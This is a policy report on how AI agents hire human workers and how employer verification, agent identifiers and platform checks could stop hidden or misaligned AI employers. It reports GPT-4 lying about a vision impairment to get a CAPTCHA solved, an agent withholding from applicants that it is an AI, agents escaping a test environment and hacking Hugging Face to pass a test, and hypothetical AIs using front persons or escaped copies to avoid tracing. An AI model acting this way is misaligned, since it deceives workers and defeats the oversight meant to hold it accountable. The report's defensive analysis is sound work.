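# Employer verification as a defense against AI systems recruiting human workers

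## How an AI system can hire people, and what employer verification would change

Employer verification means any check that establishes who is behind an offer of work, whatever the legal form of the work. Most such checks were developed for human employers. For example, a labour ministry may license recruiters, or a job site may ask a company for its registration number. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction, can also hire people if it has access to money. It can post jobs, send messages and pay workers, and the person hired may not know that software made the offer. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could use hiring to act in the physical world. Applying employer verification to AI agents is a proposal for making such hiring harder.

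### Why software would need people

A human proxy is a person who carries out tasks for an AI system, knowingly or not. The most obvious reason to use one is that an AI agent has no eyes or hands. Bhatt, in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, gives the example of a car insurer whose AI agent can open a claim after a collision but cannot photograph the dent. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists more tasks on its company page for *RentAHuman*: recording household chores to train robots, taking pictures inside shops, picking up supplies, and organising a local event.

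Bhatt adds that agents also need people to bear liability, a need that better robots would not remove. OpenAI's shopping agent Operator picks the goods and then hands the checkout to the user, who is responsible for the purchase. The law likewise requires a person or a company on the other side of a lease or employment contract. A misaligned AI would face all of these limits, and it would have an extra reason to use people, because a human proxy can enter a building or sign for a parcel without anyone connecting the act to a machine.

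### What has happened so far

The best-known early case is a 2023 test of GPT-4, done before OpenAI released the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was checking GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers set up the exercise and carried out steps the model could not, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a worker than that it could hire one.

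Three years later, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can book and pay people, on 1 February 2026, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). Many of the early tasks were stunts. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes offers of $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it and $5 for photos of things an AI might find "fascinating or confusing". It also describes an ordinary request to collect a parcel from a post office. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. The company has since joined Y Combinator's Spring 2026 batch with a team of three, and it claims live deployments that include data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat.

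The sign-up figures are large, but they all come from the company and don't agree well. The Decoder reported the founder's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours, while Becher gives 1,000 on the second day and another 145,000 a day later. Becher put the total at more than 590,000 by mid-March. The platform's home page, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles across over 100 countries, so the count had reached three quarters of its present level within six weeks of launch.

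In March, Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs on RentAHuman, which is fewer than one for every hundred profiles. The site's home page gives no count of completed jobs. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched the site on 31 May and found 980 listings, plus one on a rival site, Human Pages, and none on a third, GoHireHumans. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, the platforms labelled 72 as posted by an agent or bot, under 20 display names, and nobody has verified those labels. RentAHuman is therefore good evidence that hundreds of thousands of people will sign up to work for an AI, but much weaker evidence that many AIs are hiring.

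Better evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company run by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson that studies how AI agents behave in real businesses. The founders signed a lease in San Francisco and put an agent named Luna in charge of a shop there with a fairly simple prompt. According to *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026), Luna worked out that the shop needed someone to open it every day, wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, interviewed 20 candidates and made offers to a handful. It made some offers about three minutes into the call. It also turned down people with computer science backgrounds, in one case because the candidate had no retail experience. The founders told Leib that they did not intervene in the hiring. Accounts differ on how many people took jobs. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires reports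 three employees, at least one of them part-time.

Andon Labs has repeated the exercise with a café in Stockholm, where an agent named Mona advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, held phone interviews and hired the baristas (Euronews, 2026). The agents' recruitment worked, although they were not good at business. When Leib wrote in April, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales. Neither case involved a hidden employer. Fortune notes that Andon Labs itself formally employs the San Francisco staff, with guaranteed pay and legal protection, so anyone who wanted to know who was behind Luna could find a company with a lease.

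### One hire, step by step

A hire has five steps: the employer advertises the job, selects a worker, gives instructions, confirms the work and pays. The worker can see little about the employer at any step.

On RentAHuman, a developer connects an agent to the platform through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The agent can then search profiles by location and hourly rate and message one person directly, or post a public listing, which the site calls a bounty. The worker sees the client, who posts and pays for the task, as a display name next to a description and a price. Any label identifying the client as a human or an agent comes from the client or the platform. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, concluded from the postings that workers have "no reliable signal" of whether the client is a human or an agent. However, *From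 Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that such findings need to be replicated on other platforms before they are generalised.

An ordinary job board may reveal even less. Luna did not disclose in its listing that it was an AI, and RetailWire quotes its stated reason, that the information would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That prediction was probably right. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation fell by about a quarter when jobseekers were told that an AI was doing the matching. An AI boss might deter more people or fewer than an AI matchmaker, but any employer that wants applicants has a motive not to mention AI. Some sites do enforce rules against AI accounts. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up with AI agents and gave each a LinkedIn profile, and LinkedIn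 soon banned nearly all of them under its anti-bot policy. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the last one, "Kyle", which had invented a Stanford degree, had collected more than 300 connections before its ban.

During selection, workers reveal more about themselves than employers do. A RentAHuman profile lists skills, location and rate, and workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. The site instructs clients to check that verification before choosing a worker, or to let an AI agent make the match. An interview at least gives the candidate a chance to ask questions. According to RetailWire, Luna's interviews lasted five to 15 minutes on Google Meet, and Luna did most of the talking. Andon Labs wrote that Luna disclosed being an AI "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". A candidate who didn't ask could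 have taken the job without knowing. Asking also helps only if the agent answers truthfully, which GPT-4 did not do in 2023.

The agent then sends instructions, which tell the worker what to do but usually not why. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes how this could go wrong. In its example, someone tells an agent to find out a particular person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when someone leaves a certain building in the morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. As far as any of the three can tell, nobody is being followed. A worker who would refuse to stalk a stranger has no reason to refuse the task, because only the agent and whoever instructed it have the whole plan. Screening the listings one at a time would also miss the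 stalking.

The client then asks for proof that the work was done. RentAHuman workers typically upload a photo with a timestamp or location tag, which the agent reviews. YeckehZaare found requests for photo proof in 37.1% of the 779 task listings, and requests for something that identified the individual worker in 30.9%. By this stage the client may have the worker's face, location and name, while the worker still knows the client only by a display name.

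Workers learn little more about the client from the payment. The platform holds the client's money in escrow and releases it once the client approves the work. At launch, workers were paid in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Becher lists cryptocurrency, the card processor Stripe and platform credits, while the JURIST author found ordinary card and bank transfers on the payment page. With any of these methods, the worker receives a payout from the platform, which need not reveal who funded it. Sometimes no payout arrives. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian report drawing on the magazine Futurism, describes a man in Mexico whom an AI agent picked to release a captured lobster into the sea. The system showed a payment, but after two days of work he said he had received nothing.

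### Who might be behind the offer

The worker sees much the same thing whoever the employer is, but the results of an employer check will differ greatly depending on whether the AI agent has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, who can answer for what it does.

In the cases that reporters have followed up, a human was using an agent to hire. In the lobster story, human operators supervised throughout, though they credited the AI with most of the decisions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka insanları kiralayıp çalıştırdı! İşçiler kabusu yaşadı* retells how the WIRED journalist Reece Rogers tried working through RentAHuman and won a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic. The job turned out to be marketing for an AI start-up. He decided against it and found ten follow-up messages the next day, one every 30 minutes. This is the documented kind of case, and the one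 where verification is most likely to work, because there is a person to find. The agent lets that person recruit, brief and nag a great many workers at once.

An agent might also hire in ways its principal never asked for, though the evidence for this is partial. Mehta and Deshkumar saw postings that looked like an agent acting on its own but could not rule out a person behind them. Luna tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan for a shop in San Francisco, according to an NBC News report cited by RetailWire, but this was a mistake rather than a deliberate scheme. Outside hiring, agents have gone far beyond their instructions. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* recounts how around 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in order to do well on the test. Human Resources Director's *AI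 agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports another test, disclosed by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the agent's actions reached members of the public. It is easy to imagine an agent that recruits people as Luna did and also exceeds its instructions, but none of these accounts describes an agent secretly hiring people for a purpose its principal would reject. If that happened, verification would lead to an honest firm that did not know what its agent was doing, which would still be useful because the firm could switch the agent off.

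The remaining possibility is an agent with no principal at all, which is hypothetical in the accounts of RentAHuman and Andon Labs. The JURIST commentary borrows a 1986 thought experiment from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own stock until it has no owner, while outsiders hardly notice. The Social Europe article argues that AI agents cannot originate goals, so responsibility always rests with whoever set the goal. Even if that is right, an agent could keep pursuing a goal after the person who set it has lost control of the agent or died. A check would then have no principal to identify, so the agent would have to fail it or use a front person, a real and verifiable person or firm whose identity hides the true employer.

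### Workers who cannot afford to ask

How closely a worker examines a strange offer depends a good deal on what other work is available. Informal work is work outside labour registration, tax and social insurance, in law or in practice. In a collapsed economy, war or state failure has destroyed most formal jobs and the state's ability to register, inspect and enforce. Informal workers and people in collapsed economies may be used to working without a contract or payslip, so an employer they can't identify is less of a warning sign. People in a collapsed economy also have no working inspectorate to ask about an employer.

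This lets a remote employer hire cheaply and face few questions. Someone who needs today's pay to buy today's food will find it much harder to ignore an odd errand from a nameless client than someone with a salary. The quarter of jobseekers who dropped out when they heard about the AI could presumably afford to lose the work, though the experiment did not test this. Competition for work already pushes in the same direction. Rogers cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing. A misaligned AI could not move every errand to the poorest places, because some physical tasks have to be done in a particular location. But it could move tasks that can be done anywhere, and it would have reason to prefer places where no one inspects.

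The existing marketplace doesn't serve these workers well. When the JURIST writer tried to sign up from Iran, RentAHuman told him that bounties were not available in his country. He points out that people under sanctions or with limited banking systems are least able to collect a card or bank payment. An employer determined to hire them would probably need a broker, a local intermediary who takes an order for work and hires others to do it. This would put one more person between the worker and whoever is paying.

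### Where the four defenses would act

Employer verification could work even if only a platform, a bank or an authority learns who the employer is, provided it can act on that information. A know-your-employer check would require the platform or recruiter to identify the client before the advertisement appears, much as the law requires banks to identify their customers. An agent identifier is a credential that links an AI agent to a registered principal. A platform or worker could demand it at first contact, when the agent is selecting and instructing people. Payment tracing starts at the last step and follows the worker's pay back to the account that funded it. A reporting line gives workers somewhere to raise suspicions when they receive the instructions or the demand for proof.

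## Checking who the client is on gig platforms

A know-your-employer check acts earlier than the other three defenses, because a platform can turn a client away before any worker sees the offer. Platforms already use most parts of this check, but mainly on workers. Its main weakness is that a client can pass by borrowing or buying someone else's identity.

### How a full check would work

The nearest legal model for a know-your-employer check is Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online marketplaces to identify their sellers. CCPC's *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from Ireland's consumer regulator, lists what a marketplace must collect before a seller can start: a name, address, phone number, email address, copy of an identity document, payment account details and trade registry number, plus a statement from the seller that everything on offer is legal. A gig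 platform would collect the same things from a client before publishing the client's first task. If the client is a company, the platform would also identify its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it.

Each item needs its own kind of proof. The platform can confirm a legal name by comparing a government identity document with a selfie or short video, which makes a stolen scan less useful. It can look up a registration number in the public register to confirm that the company exists, but anybody can copy a number from there, so the platform also has to establish that the person opening the account acts for the company, for instance by sending a code to a work email address. The beneficial owner is the hardest item to confirm, because many countries keep no open record of owners and some registers file what the company declares without checking it. A test charge shows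 that a payment card works but not who is using it, so the platform should also compare the name on the card or bank account with the name on the identity document. If software will run the account, the platform also needs an agent identifier or another record of which verified person or company is responsible for the agent.

Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance services, already runs most of these checks on freelancers. According to Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information*, a freelancer with employees must verify a phone number, enter the business's details, prove that the business exists and submit an identity document. But freelancers declare their own status, and those who say that Fiverr is not their main job need only a phone number and a security question. A client check would need to avoid this weakness, because dishonest clients would call themselves private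 individuals if that let them through with a similarly light check.

The platform must then decide what to tell the worker. A "verified" badge shows only that the platform knows who the client is, while a legal name lets the worker look the client up or ask other workers. Article 30 requires marketplaces to display a seller's name, contact details and registry number. Displaying the same details for a private person who wants a shelf put up would show a home address to anyone browsing, so a platform might reasonably publish company names but reveal a household's details only to the worker it hires.

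Workers seem to use information about a client's identity when they have it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they often saw only a client's display name. Turkopticon's *Basics of how to be a good requester*, advice from a site where those workers reviewed their clients, describes people who hesitated to do more than a few tasks for an unknown name and did more once they could connect it to a person at a major university. Some avoided a research project on spam filters because they suspected that spammers had posted it. These are anecdotes, but they also show why a false identity is useful to a client, since workers will take on more work for a respectable name they recognise.

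Finally, the platform has to repeat the check when an account changes its payment method, name or country, or suddenly posts far more jobs than before. The sign-up check is weak evidence about who is using an account that its owner has since sold.

### What platforms ask of clients now

Upwork, another large freelance marketplace, comes closest to a full check, but it checks clients at its discretion, and not always before they hire. According to an Upwork help page, clients may have to provide government identification, a selfie or video call, a phone number and confirmation of their location. Once notified, a client has seven days to comply before Upwork may put the account on hold, and Upwork can ask again later. Upwork's *Know Your Customer (KYC) identity information* also describes regular checks on legal name, date of birth, address and tax number, some of which need no new information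 from the user. These checks are serious for a client who stays for months, but someone who wants one errand done could post it, approve the result and leave within the seven days.

Workers on Upwork can also see whether Upwork has verified a client's payment method, but clients can post jobs, and sometimes hire, before that happens. Upwork warns workers that it cannot pay them until the client finishes verification, and lets them decide whether to risk starting early. This protects workers who wait, but does little to stop a client who wants the work done and doesn't intend to pay for it.

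For companies, the check mostly covers the person using the account. According to Upwork's *Verify your identity as an Enterprise client*, clients must provide a photo identity document and may also have to provide a selfie, phone number and location. The page doesn't mention a company registration number or beneficial owner. Upwork may have more information about its large customers in its contracts with them, but under the published procedure, an employee of a shell company could pass without Upwork learning who owns the company. Upwork deletes its image of the document after 30 days, and its identity contractor keeps documents for up to a year and selfies for up to three, so an investigation that opens two years after a hire may find a selfie but no identity document.

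Fiverr requires much less of clients than of freelancers. Fiverr's *Setting up your client profile* says that a client activates an account by entering a code from an email and can appear to workers under a nickname. Fiverr's *Phone verification* says that clients who register by email must also verify a phone number before they contact anyone. Clients who log in through Google, Apple or Facebook are exempt, but freelancers who do so are not. Workers can see the client's country, which Fiverr sets from the place of registration. A client must send in a document such as a utility bill to correct the country, but not to hire someone.

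LinkedIn, where employers advertise ordinary jobs, puts more emphasis on the link between a person and a company. According to HR Dive, its job posts have since 2023 been able to show whether the poster belongs to an official company page, has confirmed a work email or workplace, or has passed an identity document check. Help Net Security's *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles* describes a later rule that anyone who lists a title such as "Recruiter" must verify their workplace. Upwork's published procedure lacks this check. The rule only covers people who list such a title, though, and ordinary members can also advertise jobs. In *How to post a job on LinkedIn in 2026*, the recruitment software vendor 100Hires tells employers that LinkedIn may run a card check on a free post and sometimes asks for government identification when it has little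 reason to trust a new account. Company pages can get a verified mark by paying for a premium subscription, and TechRadar's *LinkedIn is forcing recruiters and executives alike to verify themselves* reports that they keep the mark after they stop paying. That is fair to small businesses, but it means the mark only shows that a page passed a check in the past.

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* tied each client to an existing Amazon shopping or cloud account, banned multiple registrations, and disclaimed any responsibility for "performing any screening of Requesters or Workers". Amazon probably knew who most clients were, since it billed them, but it promised workers nothing about them. The site no longer exists. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as its last day and says users can consult their transaction history until 28 January 2027.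 After that date, a worker who later suspects a past client will have to rely on whatever records they saved.

RentAHuman's home page describes the verification of workers but no check on clients. RentAHuman may ask clients for more information when they pay, and its card processor has its own rules. Still, RentAHuman is the platform where a worker is most likely to meet a software client, and it advertises the least information about clients.

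### Whom the law identifies

Platform law follows the same pattern as the platforms because legislators wrote most of it to protect buyers from sellers, and on a gig platform the worker is the seller.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the clearest case of a rule that checks the freelancer rather than the client. It applies to platforms where consumers conclude contracts at a distance with traders. Taylor Wessing's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2023), a law firm's overview, confirms that this covers contracts for services as well as purchases. So if a household in Lyon hires a professional designer on Fiverr, Fiverr must identify the designer, but the household, as the consumer the law protects, can use a nickname. If a company hires the designer instead, no consumer is involved and Article 30 does not require Fiverr to identify either of them. Fiverr asks freelancers who work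 as businesses to verify themselves because, according to its *Digital Services Act (DSA) Overview*, "our goal is to protect all clients". An EU client may then see the freelancer's phone number, but Fiverr never displays the client's.

Extending Article 30 to people who buy labour would be simple to draft, since the list of documents could stay the same. Platforms would probably resist, because clients bring in the money and each extra form would put some of them off. An extension would also need to address the exemption for small and micro enterprises, which the CCPC notes applies to Articles 30 to 32. Otherwise it would miss RentAHuman, the site that prompted the proposal, which had a team of three when it joined Y Combinator.

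The EU's tax reporting directive for platforms, known as DAC7, also focuses on the people who earn money through them. Platforms must collect each earner's name, address, tax number, bank details and earnings, and report this information to a tax authority. The directive covers personal services, which includes gig work, but it does not require platforms to report who paid for the work.

The US INFORM Consumers Act covers even less. It requires online marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers, meaning those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. Congress aimed it at stolen and counterfeit goods. Because it covers consumer products, it does not require platforms to verify gig workers or their clients.

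Newer labour law on platform work focuses mainly on platforms' duties to workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, helps workers establish that they are employees and restricts how platforms may manage them by algorithm. It treats the platform as the likely employer and the client as the recipient of a service. This makes sense for food delivery, where the platform sets the terms and the customer's identity hardly matters, but it fits badly when the client writes the instructions and might be dangerous. In 2025, members of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, negotiated a text as the basis for its 2026 instruments on platform work. That text also concentrates on what platforms and intermediaries owe workers.

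Financial law subjects some clients to identity checks. Upwork attributes its KYC checks to US Treasury rules under the Patriot Act, which apply because money passes through the platform. The payment firm may therefore have a record of a client's identity even where no labour or consumer law requires one, although the worker is unlikely to see it.

### What clients asked for on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace for AI agents, did not check its clients and attracted a fair number of dubious requests within weeks of opening. Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February 2026, the oldest from 5 February, to find out how many came from software and how many asked for something harmful.

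RentAHuman's servers give each client account an identifier that depends on how it connects. Based on these identifiers, 204 of 303 postings came through the website and 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels. Of the programmatic postings, 52 used an API key and 47 used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. RentAHuman could therefore tell the channels apart and could have labeled clients accurately with almost no effort, but the field meant to describe the client read "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 programmatic ones.

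A programmatic channel does not prove that an AI was in charge, because a person can write a script that uses an API key. The researchers found several further signs of automation. The busiest agent account made 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three display names, one of them "Claude". Another set of postings told workers to send results to an address that works only on the client's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. These signs make automation very likely, but they can't show who decided what to post. The count of 99 could also be too low, since a bot can operate a website through a browser.

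To measure abuse, the two researchers labelled every posting separately and then settled their disagreements. They had disagreed on whether a posting was a security concern in 24 cases. They sorted the abusive postings into six classes.

| Class | Postings | Example | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening batches of email accounts | $13 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Attending job interviews as someone else | $60 an hour |
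| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a library to confirm its opening hours | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account, with places for 500 workers | $1 |
| Passcode solicitation | 1 | Help with one-time passcodes | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Joining a crypto exchange through a referral link | $4 |

The paper's abstract gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but the body gives it as the median for all postings except two jokes priced at about a million dollars. The largest class is also the most debatable. It includes an alarming request to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them, but also the call to the library and a request to meet a man in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. The researchers argue that a client could use the same method to check when a guarded building is empty. That is true, but it means these postings are better evidence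 of what the platform allows than of bad intent.

Many workers applied for the worst jobs. The posting about email accounts drew 87 applications and the one about passcodes 79, against a median of 29 for all postings. It is much less clear how many people did the work. Clients had marked 37 postings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any of the available places. One author applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot, and heard nothing more. Clients may have been collecting free work from applicants this way, or they may just have closed old postings.

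Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules to see whether a platform could have caught the abuse. The rules look for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact details outside the platform, and many places at low pay. Together they flagged 52 postings, of which the researchers judged 51 abusive and one innocent. The rule about many places at low pay produced 35 of the flags.

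That result is better than a platform should expect in practice. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the postings, then tested them on the same postings. This order let them fit the rules to abuse they had already found, although they present it as a safeguard against circularity. The rules also flagged two borderline postings, which the researchers then relabelled as abusive. The six classes add up to 35 postings, but the researchers count 51 abuse cases when testing the rules and do not explain the difference. A fair test would apply the seven rules, unchanged, to postings from a later month.

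The dataset also covers only about two weeks, and 57.1% of the postings are from launch week, when many users were experimenting. It would be a mistake to treat one in six as the normal rate of abuse on AI hiring sites, or to blame AI for it. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse such as mass account creation in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, years before AI agents could hire anyone. The study does show that the platform published crude and openly fraudulent requests, and that some stayed up for as long as the client wanted.

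### Front persons

If RentAHuman began checking every client, a client who could not pass, whether a criminal or an AI agent with no principal, could look for a front person who would. The front person would have genuine documents, a matching selfie and a working bank account, so the platform would approve them and misidentify the employer.

The best evidence that people will sell or share verified accounts comes from the workers' side. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes a black market in accounts on sites that pay people to train AI models, chiefly Outlier, which is part of Scale AI. Outlier pays more in rich countries and asks workers for identification, a tax number and a local phone number, so an approved European or American account is worth money to someone in Kenya or India. Some owners sell their accounts, while others let a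 person abroad do the work and split the pay.

The reporters went undercover on both sides of this market. Posing as a Spanish resident in a messaging group of about 1,000 members, they soon heard from a man with a Kenyan number who wanted to open an account in their name and claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work each day. When they advertised an account of their own and offered the worker 40% of its earnings, one applicant replied that a Canadian owner already gave him 50%. They also tried to buy an account for $70, but the seller took the money, asked for and received another $30, and then demanded $50 more without handing anything over. Advertised prices are therefore poor evidence of what a working account costs, and a cheated buyer has nobody to complain to.

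Some people share accounts for reasons other than fraud. AlgorithmWatch describes families who take turns on one account, and undocumented migrants who deliver food using a friend's account. In parts of South America, people have used accounts to pay off debts. The practice is hard to eliminate because many of those involved see it as a favour or a way to get by.

AlgorithmWatch did not investigate clients' accounts, so it is a matter of inference whether the same trade would develop around them. It might be smaller, because the owner of a worker's account receives money and mainly risks a ban, while the owner of a client's account would be named on every job, and the police might question them about one. A front person who understood this would presumably want more money, but many would not understand it. An AI agent that can hire people for errands can also hire a front person, and it could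 start looking on RentAHuman, where some postings came quite close to this. One offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications, and others paid $3 to $5 to people who completed an identity check at a crypto exchange.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it watches for suspicious behaviour after sign-up and deactivates accounts. An American student who works for it in Germany said that it had begun banning far more people, and a man who ran a team of account users complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he could not work out. Checks that continue after registration evidently hurt this business, though they have not ended it.

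However, these methods may work poorly on a site like RentAHuman. Outlier can look for signs that somebody other than the owner is using an account, which is itself a breach. On a marketplace for agents, owners are supposed to let software use their accounts, so the platform would have trouble telling an honest firm that has delegated errands to an agent from a front person who has rented out a login. The platform could periodically ask the owner to appear on camera again, or to approve unusual tasks personally. A front person who has agreed to help can do both, but has to stay available and will be reminded each time of what they are lending their name to.

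Companies can serve as fronts too. A shell company has a real registration number, and a staffing agency may post tasks for customers whom the platform never meets. Asking for the beneficial owner helps with shell companies, unless the named owner is also a front. The platform could require agencies to identify their own customers, but this only moves the check one step down the chain and relies on the agency to do it properly.

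Even a successful front gives investigators a person to question and a payment account to examine, neither of which RentAHuman's display names provide. The platform can also ban that person permanently, so a client who needs many fronts must keep finding new ones.

### What identity checks and content screening each catch

Identity checks and content screening fail in different cases, so there is good reason to use both. A screening rule would flag the request for batches of email accounts whoever posted it, so using a front person would not help. An identity check alone might let the request through, since a person with a valid passport can still ask for something fraudulent, although fewer people would do so under their own name.

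The agent account with three display names is the opposite case, because screening the text of its 20 postings would not reveal that they all came from one client. Tying every posting to a verified client would reveal this, and would also stop a banned client from returning under a fourth name. Mehta and Deshkumar found a "certified" badge on several of the postings they considered abusive, so a platform has to be careful that workers don't mistake a check on the client for approval of the task.

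Tasks that look innocent one at a time are harder for either method. The JURIST commentary points out that an agent can produce hundreds of small errands, for hundreds of workers, in the time a person needs to write an email, and that the platform pays for each one automatically without anybody reviewing the whole. It asks whom a victim could hold responsible when the agent has no legal identity, the workers did not know the purpose and the platform may have disclaimed liability in its terms. If the client were verified, the victim could hold the client responsible. The platform could also review all of a client's errands together. It might then notice that one client had posted tasks about a doorway, an address and a parked car on the same street, which would seem unremarkable if three strangers had posted them.

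For this to work, the platform has to search each client's history for patterns. The seven keyword rules can't do that alone, and the search would mean examining the business of many honest clients. A careful employer could still divide its errands among several front persons, or post one on RentAHuman, one on Upwork and one on a local noticeboard. Each platform would then have one verified name and one harmless task, and no law discussed above requires platforms to share their records with each other.

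## Requiring AI agents to carry an identity

A client check identifies who opened an account, but one company may run hundreds of agents through a single account, and one agent may use accounts on several platforms. An agent identifier would stay with the agent, so a platform or investigator could find the person or company it works for. The identifier would help most when that person or company is willing to register the agent. Its value against a hidden employer depends on how platforms treat clients without one.

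### From registration to lookup

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published a design for such identifiers in August, after a workshop with 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators. If a chain of shops wanted an agent to hire people to photograph its window displays, the chain would first register the agent with a third-party registry. The registry would tie the agent to a principal, which must be a legal person (a human being or an organisation that can be sued).

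The chain would also file an agent profile. The profile lists the AI model the agent runs on, the tests it has been through, the company that provides it, the principal, what the agent may do and who approved that. It can include other details, such as a general description of the agent's goals.

The registry then issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means the identifier doesn't reveal the principal's name. In identity standards, "pairwise" usually means that each party the agent deals with sees a different identifier, so two platforms can't discover that they have the same customer by comparing identifiers.

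When the agent opens an account on a hiring platform, it presents the identifier. A bare number would be easy to copy, so digital credentials normally come with a secret key. The platform sends the agent a random message, the agent signs it with the key, and the platform checks the signature. Under the August design, the platform may ignore identity altogether, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for parts of the profile.

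The lookup happens after something has gone wrong. If a woman complains that strangers keep photographing her house, the platform can find the postings and the identifier of the agent that made them in its records. An investigator takes the identifier to the registry, much as the police look up a number plate. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process. The lookup works only if the platform kept its records, the registry checked the principal properly, and the registry will answer to a court or police force.

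For hiring, a record of what an agent is allowed to do could be more useful than the name of whoever is behind it, because a platform can check the record before anyone is hurt. Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop, tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. If Luna's profile had limited it to hiring in the Bay Area, a platform could have rejected the job automatically. The same check would stop an agent that only has permission to order stock from hiring anyone.

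The optional checks are harder to defend when AI agents are hiring people. Hadfield and colleagues want to avoid needless friction, and they point out that people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They propose stricter checks for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Hiring people is not among their examples, though it probably should be. A platform that earns money from each job has little reason to adopt stricter checks voluntarily. RentAHuman could already tell which postings came through its programmatic channels, but it labelled all of them "human".

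Pairwise identifiers also worsen a problem from the previous section. An employer that splits a surveillance job between three platforms would show each a different identifier. Only the registry could see that all three belong to one agent, and it would normally look only after a complaint. A registry could search for such patterns without a complaint, but it would then hold a running record of what every honest client's agents were doing, which the pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

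Even when a lookup succeeds, the investigator may learn very little from the company it identifies. Hadfield and colleagues describe proposals for an "A-corp", a company that humans own but only agents operate. Argentina's Congress is considering a version backed by President Javier Milei, and a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July. Hadfield and colleagues worry that people could use such companies to shift liability onto an agent. A registry that accepted an A-corp as a principal would also have to record its human owners, because otherwise an investigator could trace an agent only to more software.

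### Agents that copy, split and merge

A passport works partly because its holder stays one person, but an operator can run an AI agent as a thousand identical copies, split it into versions that develop separately, or merge it with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues want a registry to track these copies, splits and mergers, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

The simplest approach is to let all copies of an agent share one identifier. An investigator could then find the right principal but could not tell which copy had hired the worker, and cancelling the identifier would shut down every copy, including those that had done nothing wrong. Giving each copy its own identifier, with a record of its parent, solves this but requires the registry to issue huge numbers of credentials very quickly. If agents belonging to two principals merge, each principal may blame the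 other's half.

Copying an agent matters less for hiring if all the copies work for the same principal. The danger is that a copy escapes its principal's control and keeps the secret key. It could then continue hiring people under a valid identifier, and anyone who looked up that identifier would find a firm that no longer controlled the copy. Credentials that expire within hours would limit the damage, as would storing the key on a separate machine that provides signatures on request but doesn't let the agent copy the key.

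### The AI AGENT Act

A US bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would create a federal register. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm's account of the bill describes the same basic scheme as the discussion draft Warner released in June.

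The stated aim of the June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. Catching anonymous employers is not its main purpose. The draft would give people a right to send an agent of their choice to large platforms, which would have to maintain an interface for it. Using that interface would require registration.

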